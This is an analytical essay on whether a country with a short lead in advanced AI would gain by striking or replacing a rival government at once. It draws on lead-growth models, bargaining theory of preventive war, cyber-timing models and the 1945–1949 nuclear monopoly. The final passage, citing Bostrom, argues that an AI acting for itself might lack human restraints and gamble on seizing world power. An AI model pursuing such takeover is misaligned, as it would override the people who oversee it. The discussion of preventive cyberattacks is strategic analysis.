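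Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), writing that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, which represents research that everyone can use, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. On this reasoning, keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten times faster is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead was in the twentieth century.

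Christiano conceded that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that small projects such as companies could do the same. Alexander's first mover is America, so on this point Christiano is closer to him than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. Kokotajlo still thought that a company might win if it did perhaps 30% of the important research, or if it gained control of a government instead of fighting one.

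A reader of Kokotajlo's review raised a good objection to the correction. Spying and leaks depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. If discoveries come ten times faster and leaks do not, the leader can accumulate more secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was not sure it would be enough to preserve the lead.

### A three-month lead in numbers

If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead is three quarters of a doubling, so the leader's capability is about 1.7 times the rival's. If research runs ten times faster, capability doubles every 12 days. The same three-month lead is then seven and a half doublings, so the leader's capability is about 180 times the rival's.

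Which factor applies depends on who speeds up, and when.

| Whose research becomes ten times faster | Leader's capability relative to the rival's | Time for the rival to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| Both sides', from the same day | 1.7 times | 9 days |
| The leader's now, the rival's three months later at the same stage | About 180 times, once both have sped up | 3 months |
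| Only the leader's, one month on | 8 times | 12 months |

When both sides speed up on the same day, as they might if they could buy the same AI researchers, the leader has nine days to use an advantage of 1.7. When only the leader speeds up, its lead keeps growing and it need not hurry. Alexander's argument requires both a huge advantage and a deadline. Of the cases with faster research, only the one in which the rival follows the same path three months later has both.

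A tenfold speed-up is also a generous assumption. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) uses Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would plausibly make software progress three to six times faster. With that range, the factor of 180 falls to between 5 and 23, and it would be lower still if discoveries became harder as the easy ones ran out.

None of these factors converts directly into power, because "capability" does not measure anything a state can use. If it means the length of task an AI can complete, a factor of 1.7 is the difference between a job that takes a person ten hours and one that takes seventeen. That difference might matter enormously if the longer job is breaking into a command network, and not at all otherwise. A factor of 180 would not produce 180 times as many interceptors either, because factories and test ranges do not speed up with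 the research.

### Whether the feedback is running yet

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. The speedup sustains itself only if each improvement makes the next one come at least as quickly, even though researchers make the easy discoveries first and some experiments take a fixed time. Companies know how fast their own research is going, but outsiders mostly do not.

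If self-sustaining feedback were running only inside the leading American companies, the followers should be falling further behind in both points and months, so the measured gaps offer an indirect test. On Epoch's general index, the gap grew only slightly, from three months and 7 points to four months and 8 points. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the gap had narrowed by July, and Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months is near the top of AISI's range, though it comes from a different index. The gaps published up to October 2026 do not show the lead growing rapidly.

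This is weak evidence, however. Followers also use AI in their research, so feedback on both sides could leave the gap roughly unchanged. These figures also would not show a feedback loop that began this summer in one company's unreleased models.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma's February 2026 report is the most detailed attempt to work out when a temporary lead would become permanent. He studies income, and defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

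His model compares a leader and a follower in three dimensions: how good their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. The main equation is for the quality gap, *x*. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, it is

rate of change of *x* = *λx* + *βz*,

where *z* is the gap in deployment. The number *λ* (lambda) describes what the quality gap does to itself. If *λ* is negative, imitation closes the gap: at −0.14 a year, half of it disappears in about five years. If *λ* is positive, better AI builds better AI and the gap grows, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The number *β* (beta) measures how much a country learns from using its AI.

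A gap can also grow when *λ* is negative. Wide use can improve the AI, which encourages wider use, and if this loop is strong enough, the leader improves faster than others can imitate it. In the model, a shortage of hardware usually limits the loop. A richer leader can then build what Sytsma calls a hardware moat by spending its extra income on data centres, which allow more use, more learning and more income.

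He did not know the true values of these numbers, so he ran the model with 4,000 combinations drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the head start from three months to two years and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He then counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. This happened in 2,024 runs, just over half. The share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded.

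The 50% figure depends heavily on how many runs have an intelligence explosion built in, so it would be a mistake to read it as a 50% chance of economic domination. Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five eighths of his runs, or 2,500, the quality gap was set from the start to feed itself. About 78% of those runs (1,942) reached the threshold, compared with about 5% (82) of the other 1,500 or so. If only one run in five had been set up this way, and the success rates had stayed the same, about 20% of all runs would have reached the threshold.

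The upper limit for *λ* is also partly a guess. Sytsma starts from the estimate that automation would speed up software progress about fourfold. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap despite leaks and imitation. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how much would remain, which the model takes as an input.

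Some of Sytsma's other assumptions also favour a runaway leader. He assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that there are no allies or third countries. He also keeps the strength of imitation constant however large the gap becomes, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. He also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend.

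He says his claim about this kind of economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". A country with 100 times its rival's income could presumably buy overwhelming conventional forces, but the rival might still have nuclear missiles. The model also does not include the extra time needed to turn that income into weapons.

Even with its favourable assumptions, the model gives little support to the claim that the first mover has to act at once. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap, and the fastest took three. The few runs that reached it through deployment and investment alone took a median of 14.5 years. At the highest value of *λ*, the quality gap doubles through its own feedback in about 17 months, so a leader in that position gains by waiting.

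The follower has less time to act than the leader. Sytsma tested a response by the follower that begins once the leader is five times richer, and that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. The strongest response prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. In the model, a weaker early response generally worked better than a stronger late one.

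## Compare the value of acting now with the value of waiting

Premise 3, that acting now beats waiting, needs more support than Alexander's nuclear comparison provides. Political scientists have a more general theory that treats war as a failed bargain and explains when a state gains by using an advantage before it runs out.

### Why a temporary advantage can lead to war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), written 30 years before his chapter on AI and nuclear deterrence, examines why rational governments ever fight when some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off. Suppose two states dispute a province, and both think one of them has a 70% chance of winning a war over it. They could divide the province 70–30 instead and avoid the loss of lives and wealth. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why they might still fight. Governments may hide or exaggerate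 their strength and resolve, which prevents them from finding the bargain, or they may find it but face the commitment problem.

Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. One state is strong now but expects to be weaker later. Its rival is willing to promise to respect today's terms permanently, but once the rival has grown stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and nobody can enforce the promise. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage. In Alexander's argument, the first mover is the declining state because its advantage is about to run out.

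Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

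In this theory, a declining state may want to act first even if it does not expect an attack. According to Fearon, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger. An American government could be sure that China would never attack it and still want to act first, because a China with its own superintelligence could drive a harder bargain over Taiwan. Neither side has to be greedy or misinformed. In Fearon's model, both governments know each other's strength and aims perfectly, so better intelligence would not remove the motive to act first.

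Regime change is all or nothing, but Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two sides can still bargain over a prize they cannot divide. They could draw lots, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. However, a government that lost the draw would probably refuse to leave office. Powell concludes that the difficulty is again one of commitment, and that war becomes likely when there is a large, rapid shift in power.

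### A rule for when no bargain works

Powell's reasoning leads to a simple rule. Count everything the two states dispute, from today onwards, as 1, and measure costs as fractions of it. The rule then needs five numbers:

- *p* is the first mover's chance of success if it acts now.
- *c* is what acting costs the first mover.
- *q* is its chance of success once the lead is gone.
- *k* is what a conflict at that later time would cost the rival.
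- *d* is the weight on the future, meaning the share of the total that falls after the lead is gone.

If success brings everything and failure brings nothing, then a chance *p* of success is worth *p*, and acting is worth *p* − *c*.

Waiting is worth whatever the rival can credibly offer. While the lead lasts, the rival can at most give up everything, which is worth 1 − *d*. Later, it would have a 1 − *q* chance of winning a fight and would suffer harm *k* from fighting, so fighting would be worth 1 − *q* − *k* to it. It will not keep a promise that leaves it with less than that. The most it can credibly promise the first mover for that later period is therefore *q* + *k*, or everything if *q* + *k* is above 1. A larger *k* helps the first mover, because a rival that expects more harm from a fight will concede more to avoid one.

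So no bargain can satisfy the first mover if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + *k*).

Suppose *p* is 0.95, *q* is 0.5, *k* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.9. The right side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.64, so the first mover does better by acting if its cost is below 0.31. If *p* is only 0.6, the left side cannot reach 0.64, so a bargain exists whatever the cost of acting, even though the first mover's modest advantage is about to disappear.

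The speed of the change matters as well as its size. With a three-month lead, a *d* of 0.9 gives those three months a tenth of the total weight, as if the government looked only two and a half years ahead. A government that looked 20 years ahead would have a *d* of about 0.99, and concessions made during the three months would be almost worthless to it. It would act at any cost below about 0.35. If the lead instead lasted for ten of those 20 years, *d* would be 0.5, the right side would rise to 0.8, and the government would act only at a cost below 0.15.

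Nuclear retaliation affects the rule mainly through *c*. Suppose acting costs nothing if it succeeds but has a 5% chance of failing and bringing retaliation. The expected cost then exceeds 0.31 if the damage from retaliation is more than about six times the value of everything in dispute. Most governments would probably put the loss of several cities well above that.

Premise 4, the bloodless route, also affects the comparison through the costs of conflict, and it makes acting now more attractive. If those costs were zero for both sides, the right side would fall from 0.64 to 0.55, and even a first mover with a *p* of 0.6 would act. The two sides have room to bargain because fighting is costly, and a low-cost, harmless way to replace governments, available to both, would remove most of that room.

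Powell adds a reason for acting that does not depend on broken promises. Deterring an equal rival year after year may cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. This is close to Alexander's remark about having to live through the whole Cold War. If deterrence cost the first mover a tenth of everything at stake in the later period, waiting would be worth at most 0.55, and the first mover would act at any cost below 0.40.

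### How generous the rule is to peace

The rule identifies only the cases in which peace is impossible, because it assumes that the rival makes the best offer it can credibly make. In Fearon's harsher model, the rising state later demands everything it can get without provoking a war, leaving the declining state only what it would have gained by fighting, *q* − *c*. Waiting is then worth at most (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* − *c*).

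That changes the result when *p* is 0.6. If acting costs 0.2, the value of acting is 0.40. Waiting is worth 0.64 on the best terms the rival could credibly offer but only 0.37 on Fearon's terms. A deal is possible, but the first mover will accept it only if it expects the rival to show some restraint later. On Fearon's terms, the first mover prefers to act unless its cost is at least 0.5.

Both versions equate failure with total defeat, which is too pessimistic for some methods. If a failed cyberattack left the two sides evenly matched, a 60% chance of success would be worth 0.8, and acting would beat even the best bargain as long as carrying out the attack reduced that value by less than 0.16. Quiet methods that fail safely are therefore more tempting than their odds of success suggest, at least if the attacker can rely on the rival not to retaliate.

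They also treat success as permanent. Using a test from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise existing theories of the commitment problem because those theories explain why a state attacks, but not how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one side. A new government in Beijing would still have China's engineers, factories and chips, and its successors might build the same system a few years later. If success held China back for only half of the future that matters, and the two sides were evenly matched after that, acting would be worth about 0.71 before costs instead of 0.95. The first mover would then gain by acting only if doing so cost less than about 0.07.

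### A growing lead removes the hurry

In the comparison so far, the first mover's chance of success falls over time. If its lead is growing instead, *q* is higher than *p*, and waiting is better in both versions whatever the costs. The table compares four cases, with *c* at 0.2, *k* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9.

| The first mover's chance of success | Acting now | Waiting, if the rival later takes all it can | Waiting, on the best credible terms |
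|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.95 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Stays at 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Acting now is clearly better than waiting only if the first mover's chance of success starts high and then falls a long way. This is a problem for Alexander's argument, because the main reason to think a few months' lead could be decisive is an intelligence explosion, which would also tend to make the lead grow, as it did in many of Sytsma's simulations.

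The best reply to the case for waiting is that a country can lose its advantage even while its lead in AI is growing, because a rival needs only an AI good enough to spoil the first mover's plan. The rival could also steal the technology, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

This reply supports the claim that the first mover would face a deadline, but not Alexander's claim that it would act "right away". Its chance of success would probably rise while it tested its system and planned, then fall as the rival caught up. The best time to act would be near the peak, which might come weeks or months after the system first worked. The first mover would also have to recognise the peak, and could easily mistake a pause in its own progress for it.

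When one country's lead is growing, its rival has the incentive to act early. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state does not start wars, because its power grows in peacetime, while the state that is falling behind has a reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, also places the danger of war in the period before any state has superintelligence, and attributes it more to commitment problems than to hidden information. But Monteiro and Debs note that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War, so a growing lead does not guarantee that a country will wait.

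### Capabilities that spoil while they wait

An advantage can also expire even if the overall balance of power is steady, as with an attack that exploits an unknown software flaw. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev worked out when to use such a capability, which they describe by two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the capability still works next period if its owner uses it now, and persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works next period if its owner waits.

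In their model, the stakes vary from one period to the next, and the owner chooses a threshold *T*: it uses the capability when the stakes are at least *T* and otherwise waits. A low threshold means using the capability often and mostly on small occasions, while a high one risks losing it unused. The value *V* of the capability is

*V* = *uG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *uw*(*P* − *S*)],

where *u* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the value today of a unit of gain next period.

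Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with *w* at 0.9 and stealth at 0.5. If persistence is 0.98, the best threshold is 4, which gives the capability a value of about 7.5, compared with 6.4 for using it at every opportunity. If persistence is 0.8, the best threshold falls to 2, so the owner should use the capability for anything above a 1. The more confident an owner is of keeping the capability, the higher the stakes it should wait for.

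High stealth also favours early use, because the capability can then be used again. Replacing a government, however, is about the least stealthy use possible. If stealth is zero, so that the capability works only once, the formula still favours skipping the least important occasions as long as persistence is above about 0.32. So it can be right to wait even when the capability will probably be gone by the next occasion.

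Axelrod and Iliev find that if the stakes never change, the best policy is to use the capability as soon as possible. Their example is criminals with stolen credit card details. Regime change fits this case if replacing the rival's government is worth the same whenever it happens, because the first mover then gains nothing by keeping a perishable capability in reserve. But if replacing that government is valuable mainly as insurance against a war that may never come, the stakes are usually low and very occasionally enormous, and the case for waiting is strongest in the model under those conditions.

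The model does not quite fit Alexander's example, because it assumes the same risk of losing the capability in every period, whereas his first mover knows roughly when the rival will catch up. To see how a deadline changes the answer, suppose the capability works once and expires after three monthly opportunities, each valued by a roll of the same die. The owner does best to act only on a 5 or 6 in the first month, on a 4 or higher in the second, and on any roll in the third. The owner should become less selective as the deadline approaches, but the deadline is no reason to act on the first day.

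Persistence used to be high for many software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox. That figure predates AI systems that could search for flaws. If the rival's models are only months behind and it uses them to check its own networks, persistence could now be far lower. That would strengthen the case for early use of cyber capabilities in particular.

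The model's main historical case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably would not have stayed usable for long if held back, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high. Under these conditions the model predicts immediate use, which is apparently what happened. The worm delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps six months, a modest effect for such a sophisticated weapon and much less than replacing a government.

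Acting at once can lower *p* in the rule, as Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco shows. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and kept its critical systems on separate networks. Errors in the attackers' program suggested that they had hurried.

A country also cannot bargain with a capability it has to keep secret. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50% if the attack began immediately. Similarly, a first mover with a hidden cyberweapon might prefer a deal to an attack but have no safe way to show its rival why it should offer one.

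### What the rule leaves out about governments

The rule treats a state as one person who knows the odds. Nobody knows *p* or *q* for a technology that does not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly puts *q* at 0.5 has the same incentive to act as one that correctly puts it there.

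Uncertainty about how the lead will change favours waiting, though. Suppose the first mover has a 95% chance of success now and thinks its later chance is equally likely to stay at 95% or fall to 50%. On the best credible terms, waiting is worth 1 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, or 0.82 on average. The largest loss from attacking at which acting now is still better falls from 0.31 to 0.13. A government can also reconsider after waiting a month, but it can't undo an attack.

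Domestic politics could strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. A leader who expects to leave office in two years may care little about the balance of power after that, which lowers *d* and weakens the preventive motive. But Powell describes how a shift of power between factions inside a country can cause an international war that a united state would have avoided. The faction that controls the first superintelligence cannot trust its successors to use the system as it would, so if it expects to lose the next election, it may have a reason to act now even if the country's lead is not shrinking.

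Law and morality are harder to fit in, but one way is to count them as part of *c*. Axelrod and Iliev do something like this with Stuxnet when they write that its users should have considered the harm of breaking the precedent against industrial sabotage by cyberattack. A first mover that replaced a government would set a much larger precedent, and every other state would have to consider whether it was next. But many people think that overthrowing a foreign government because it may become strong is wrong, however low *c* is. Alexander, who attributes American restraint in the 1940s to decency, is closer to this view. If leaders think this way, no value of *p* settles whether they would act.

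A more practical objection is that compromise usually wastes fewer resources and carries less risk than conquest. A state with vastly better AI could become very rich by selling what the AI produces, and a rival weak enough to defeat easily is hardly a threat. Trade strengthens this objection. If peaceful trade made the total available 20% larger than it would be after a conquest, the best credible bargain in the first example would be worth 0.84 instead of 0.64, and acting would be the better choice only if its cost were below 0.11.

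The commitment problem is the standard answer to this objection. Fearon accepts that there is a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, and explains why states may fight anyway. A rival that is weak today will not be weak once it has its own superintelligence, and a first mover that has grown rich through trade will then have more to lose. The objection is most convincing when the lead is growing or the rival can make promises that it will have reason to keep. When the lead is large but about to vanish, the objection mainly shows how much both sides would lose by failing to reach a deal.

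Even there, the theory does not predict an attack. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of this literature, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

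## Check the comparison with the American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the kind of temporary advantage that the theory of preventive war describes, but it did not attack. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander assumes that America would have won automatically and that only its leaders' decency held them back. If he is right, the monopoly is good evidence that such an advantage creates a strong incentive to use it. If America could not have won easily, its restraint is less surprising, and the precedent is a poor guide to how a first mover that could win easily would act.

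### What von Neumann said, and when

Alexander dates von Neumann's wish to attack to 1947. The remark people usually quote comes from his obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), which reports that he was saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair doesn't name anyone who heard him say it. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) traces the quotation through two later books to the same obituary. The best-known sentence in favour of preventive nuclear war therefore seems to rest on one journalist's report.

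The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so if von Neumann made the remark in 1950, he was recommending an attack after the monopoly had ended.

Blair also writes that after the Second World War von Neumann urged the United States to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. That is the view Alexander describes. Blair gives no year, but 1947 would fit. Von Neumann argued for this partly because the American advantage would expire, and partly because he thought that world government was inevitable and that nobody could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

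### Whether Russell proposed a strike or a threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Blitz argues that Russell proposed only to threaten war, and that his aim was to prevent one.

Russell's statements vary a good deal. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. A month later he published an article calling for an American-led confederation. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified and a pretext easy to find. From 1946 his main demand was that the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy. His most warlike statement is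 in a private letter of May 1948, in which he expected a war to ruin Western Europe for centuries but still thought it worthwhile.

The public controversy began with a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in November 1948. He said that if Soviet policy did not change, the choices were war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission, and made clear that he preferred the first. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered a call for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition Russell attached.

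Russell's later accounts don't settle whether he advocated preventive war. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996). According to Blitz, Russell then added that he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviets and had thought war might be necessary if they kept refusing. He also said that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called.

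Scholars have read this differently. Ray Perkins is willing to call the policy a form of preventive war, but stresses that it was conditional and that Russell apparently believed it would not require fighting. Douglas Lackey doubts that the condition makes much difference. Russell's biographer Ronald Clark thought the Westminster talk came "perilously close" to urging preventive war. Andrew Bone records that the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn Russell's statements "on the desirability of a preventive war".

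Blitz is right about the public statements, so Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to say that Russell proposed strikes. But Russell's position was closer to that than Blitz suggests, because in 1948 he expected the Soviets to refuse his demand and was willing to accept the war that would follow. His policy was compellence with a demand well short of regime change. It resembles the deal that Alexander hopes for, except that the Soviets would have agreed to it under threat.

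### How many bombs there were

Neither man had to plan the attack, and those who did had very few nuclear weapons, according to official figures from the Department of Energy (1993). The table compares these figures with higher ones from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* that also appear in reference works.

| Year | Official stockpile | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
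| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series probably come from the same data, though they look inconsistent. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The official figure of 13 for 1947 is the number at the end of June, so Gartner's higher figures seem to be estimates for each December. The official numbers were not public until the Energy Secretary released them in 1993, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) explains.

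Even these numbers overstate the strength of the arsenal in 1947, when, according to Alexander, von Neumann wanted to attack. When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman that April, the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs and had fully assembled none of them. Each bomb weighed more than five tons, and a trained team needed most of a day to put one together.

The Department of Energy figures cast doubt on a suggestion by one member of KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book that America could have attacked with its first few bombs and quickly built more. They show seven bombs built in 1946 and four in 1947. A government at war would have tried to go faster, but important components were in short supply. In September 1945, air force planners put the minimum requirement at 123 bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought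 this was too many, partly because he expected each bomb to destroy a larger area. The United States did not have 123 bombs until about the beginning of 1949.

The United States also had few aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that through 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers modified for atomic weapons, all in one group based at Roswell, New Mexico. The crews were not ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned, even though nobody was shooting at them.

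### What an atomic offensive would have done

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked for a study of what the planned air offensive against the Soviet Union would achieve. The committee that carried it out had two officers each from the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon. It reported in May 1949, when the American nuclear stockpile was more than ten times as large as in 1947. The report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days.

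They made a very generous assumption, which was that every bomb would reach its target area. They also assumed that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. On that basis they estimated that:

- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%, though not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million living in the target cities.
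- The oil industry would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short.
- The Soviet army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", although shortages would weaken it later.

The committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken the leadership's power over the people. The attack would confirm what the government had told most Soviet citizens about foreign enemies and make them more willing to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but the Allies would have to exploit that hope quickly with armies and propaganda or lose the chance.

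This is hard to reconcile with an automatic American victory. America might well have won eventually, since it had the larger economy and would have kept building bombs. But the war would have been long, and Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Europe, which America wanted to protect. The Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

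Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". Their judgement about morale is the least certain part of their report. In draft comments of July 1949, attached to the report, the Joint Chiefs accepted the conclusions in general but treated the psychological ones as informed opinion on a subject that allows no firm evaluation. The Chiefs also expected the speed of the destruction to slow Soviet recovery. But they had ordered a separate study of how many bombers would get through, and the damage would be smaller if any did not.

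### What the monopoly achieved as a threat

A country can benefit from having a bomb without dropping it. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviets objected to the verification arrangements and kept building their own bomb. The United States never backed the plan with the threat that Russell wanted, so the plan's failure does not prove that the threat would have failed.

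In Eastern Europe, Stalin tightened his control over Poland, Hungary and Romania during the monopoly, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Four months later Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. An airlift kept the city supplied, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American atomic power may have helped to deter him from shooting at the transport aircraft or invading Western Europe, but it did not make him withdraw from any territory he already held.

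The American diplomat George Kennan gave one reason in 1947. As Blitz quotes him, tactless threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it could not yield, even when common sense favoured yielding. Secrecy about the size of the arsenal may also have weakened any threat. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, asked whether America had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports his complaint that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the number. Secrecy hid how weak the arsenal was, but a government that hides its strength also finds it hard to convince a rival that resistance is hopeless.

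The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether such threats work over a longer period in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), using 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force. Threats by states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 32% of cases, and threats by nuclear states in 20%. Nuclear states may make harder demands, so the gap doesn't show that the bomb makes threats less effective. But after allowing for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons help.

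Other researchers disagree. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) studied a wider range of international crises, including ones where the nuclear state was defending something, and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without the bomb. Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads won more often. Because his sample excludes nuclear monopolies, it is more relevant to a nuclear-armed rival today than to 1945–1949. All of these studies may also miss rivals that gave way before anyone threatened them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but they could not count concessions that left no record.

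Their explanation is more useful here than their percentages. They argue that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither well, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it and using them would bring fear and condemnation. A superintelligence that could disable an army without killing anyone might do both. So the poor record of nuclear threats is weak evidence against Alexander's argument, and their theory implies that a bloodless capability that did its user little harm would compel other states far better than the bomb did.

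### Why America held back

The fullest official answer is in NSC-68, the April 1950 policy paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War. NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly on the grounds that it was unlikely to work. The paper estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia.

They also had moral and political objections. In the passage Blitz reprints, they write that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that the shock of responsibility would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was a just war, making it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. Even victory would bring America little closer to winning the ideological contest. Alexander is therefore right that morality mattered. But the same officials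 believed the attack would fail to achieve its purpose, so we cannot tell from this case what they would have done with a weapon they expected to work.

Bostrom uses the American monopoly as an example in *Superintelligence*, and lists five things that could stop a human organisation from turning a decisive advantage into world domination:

1. Its aims are limited. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of a much larger empire.
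2. It does not simply maximise expected gain. It may follow moral rules, or settle for a result that is good enough.
3. It is confused or uncertain about what would happen.
4. Its members have trouble coordinating and may not trust one another with the power they would gain.
5. Taking over is costly.

He thinks an AI acting for itself might lack most of these restraints. No amount of resources or power might be enough to satisfy its goals, and it would not necessarily follow moral rules. It could predict the results better, use methods that take fewer resources, and work with copies of itself without fear of betrayal. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant said the United States would probably have refused an even chance of dominating the world or being destroyed, while an AI with no aversion to risk might think the gamble worthwhile.

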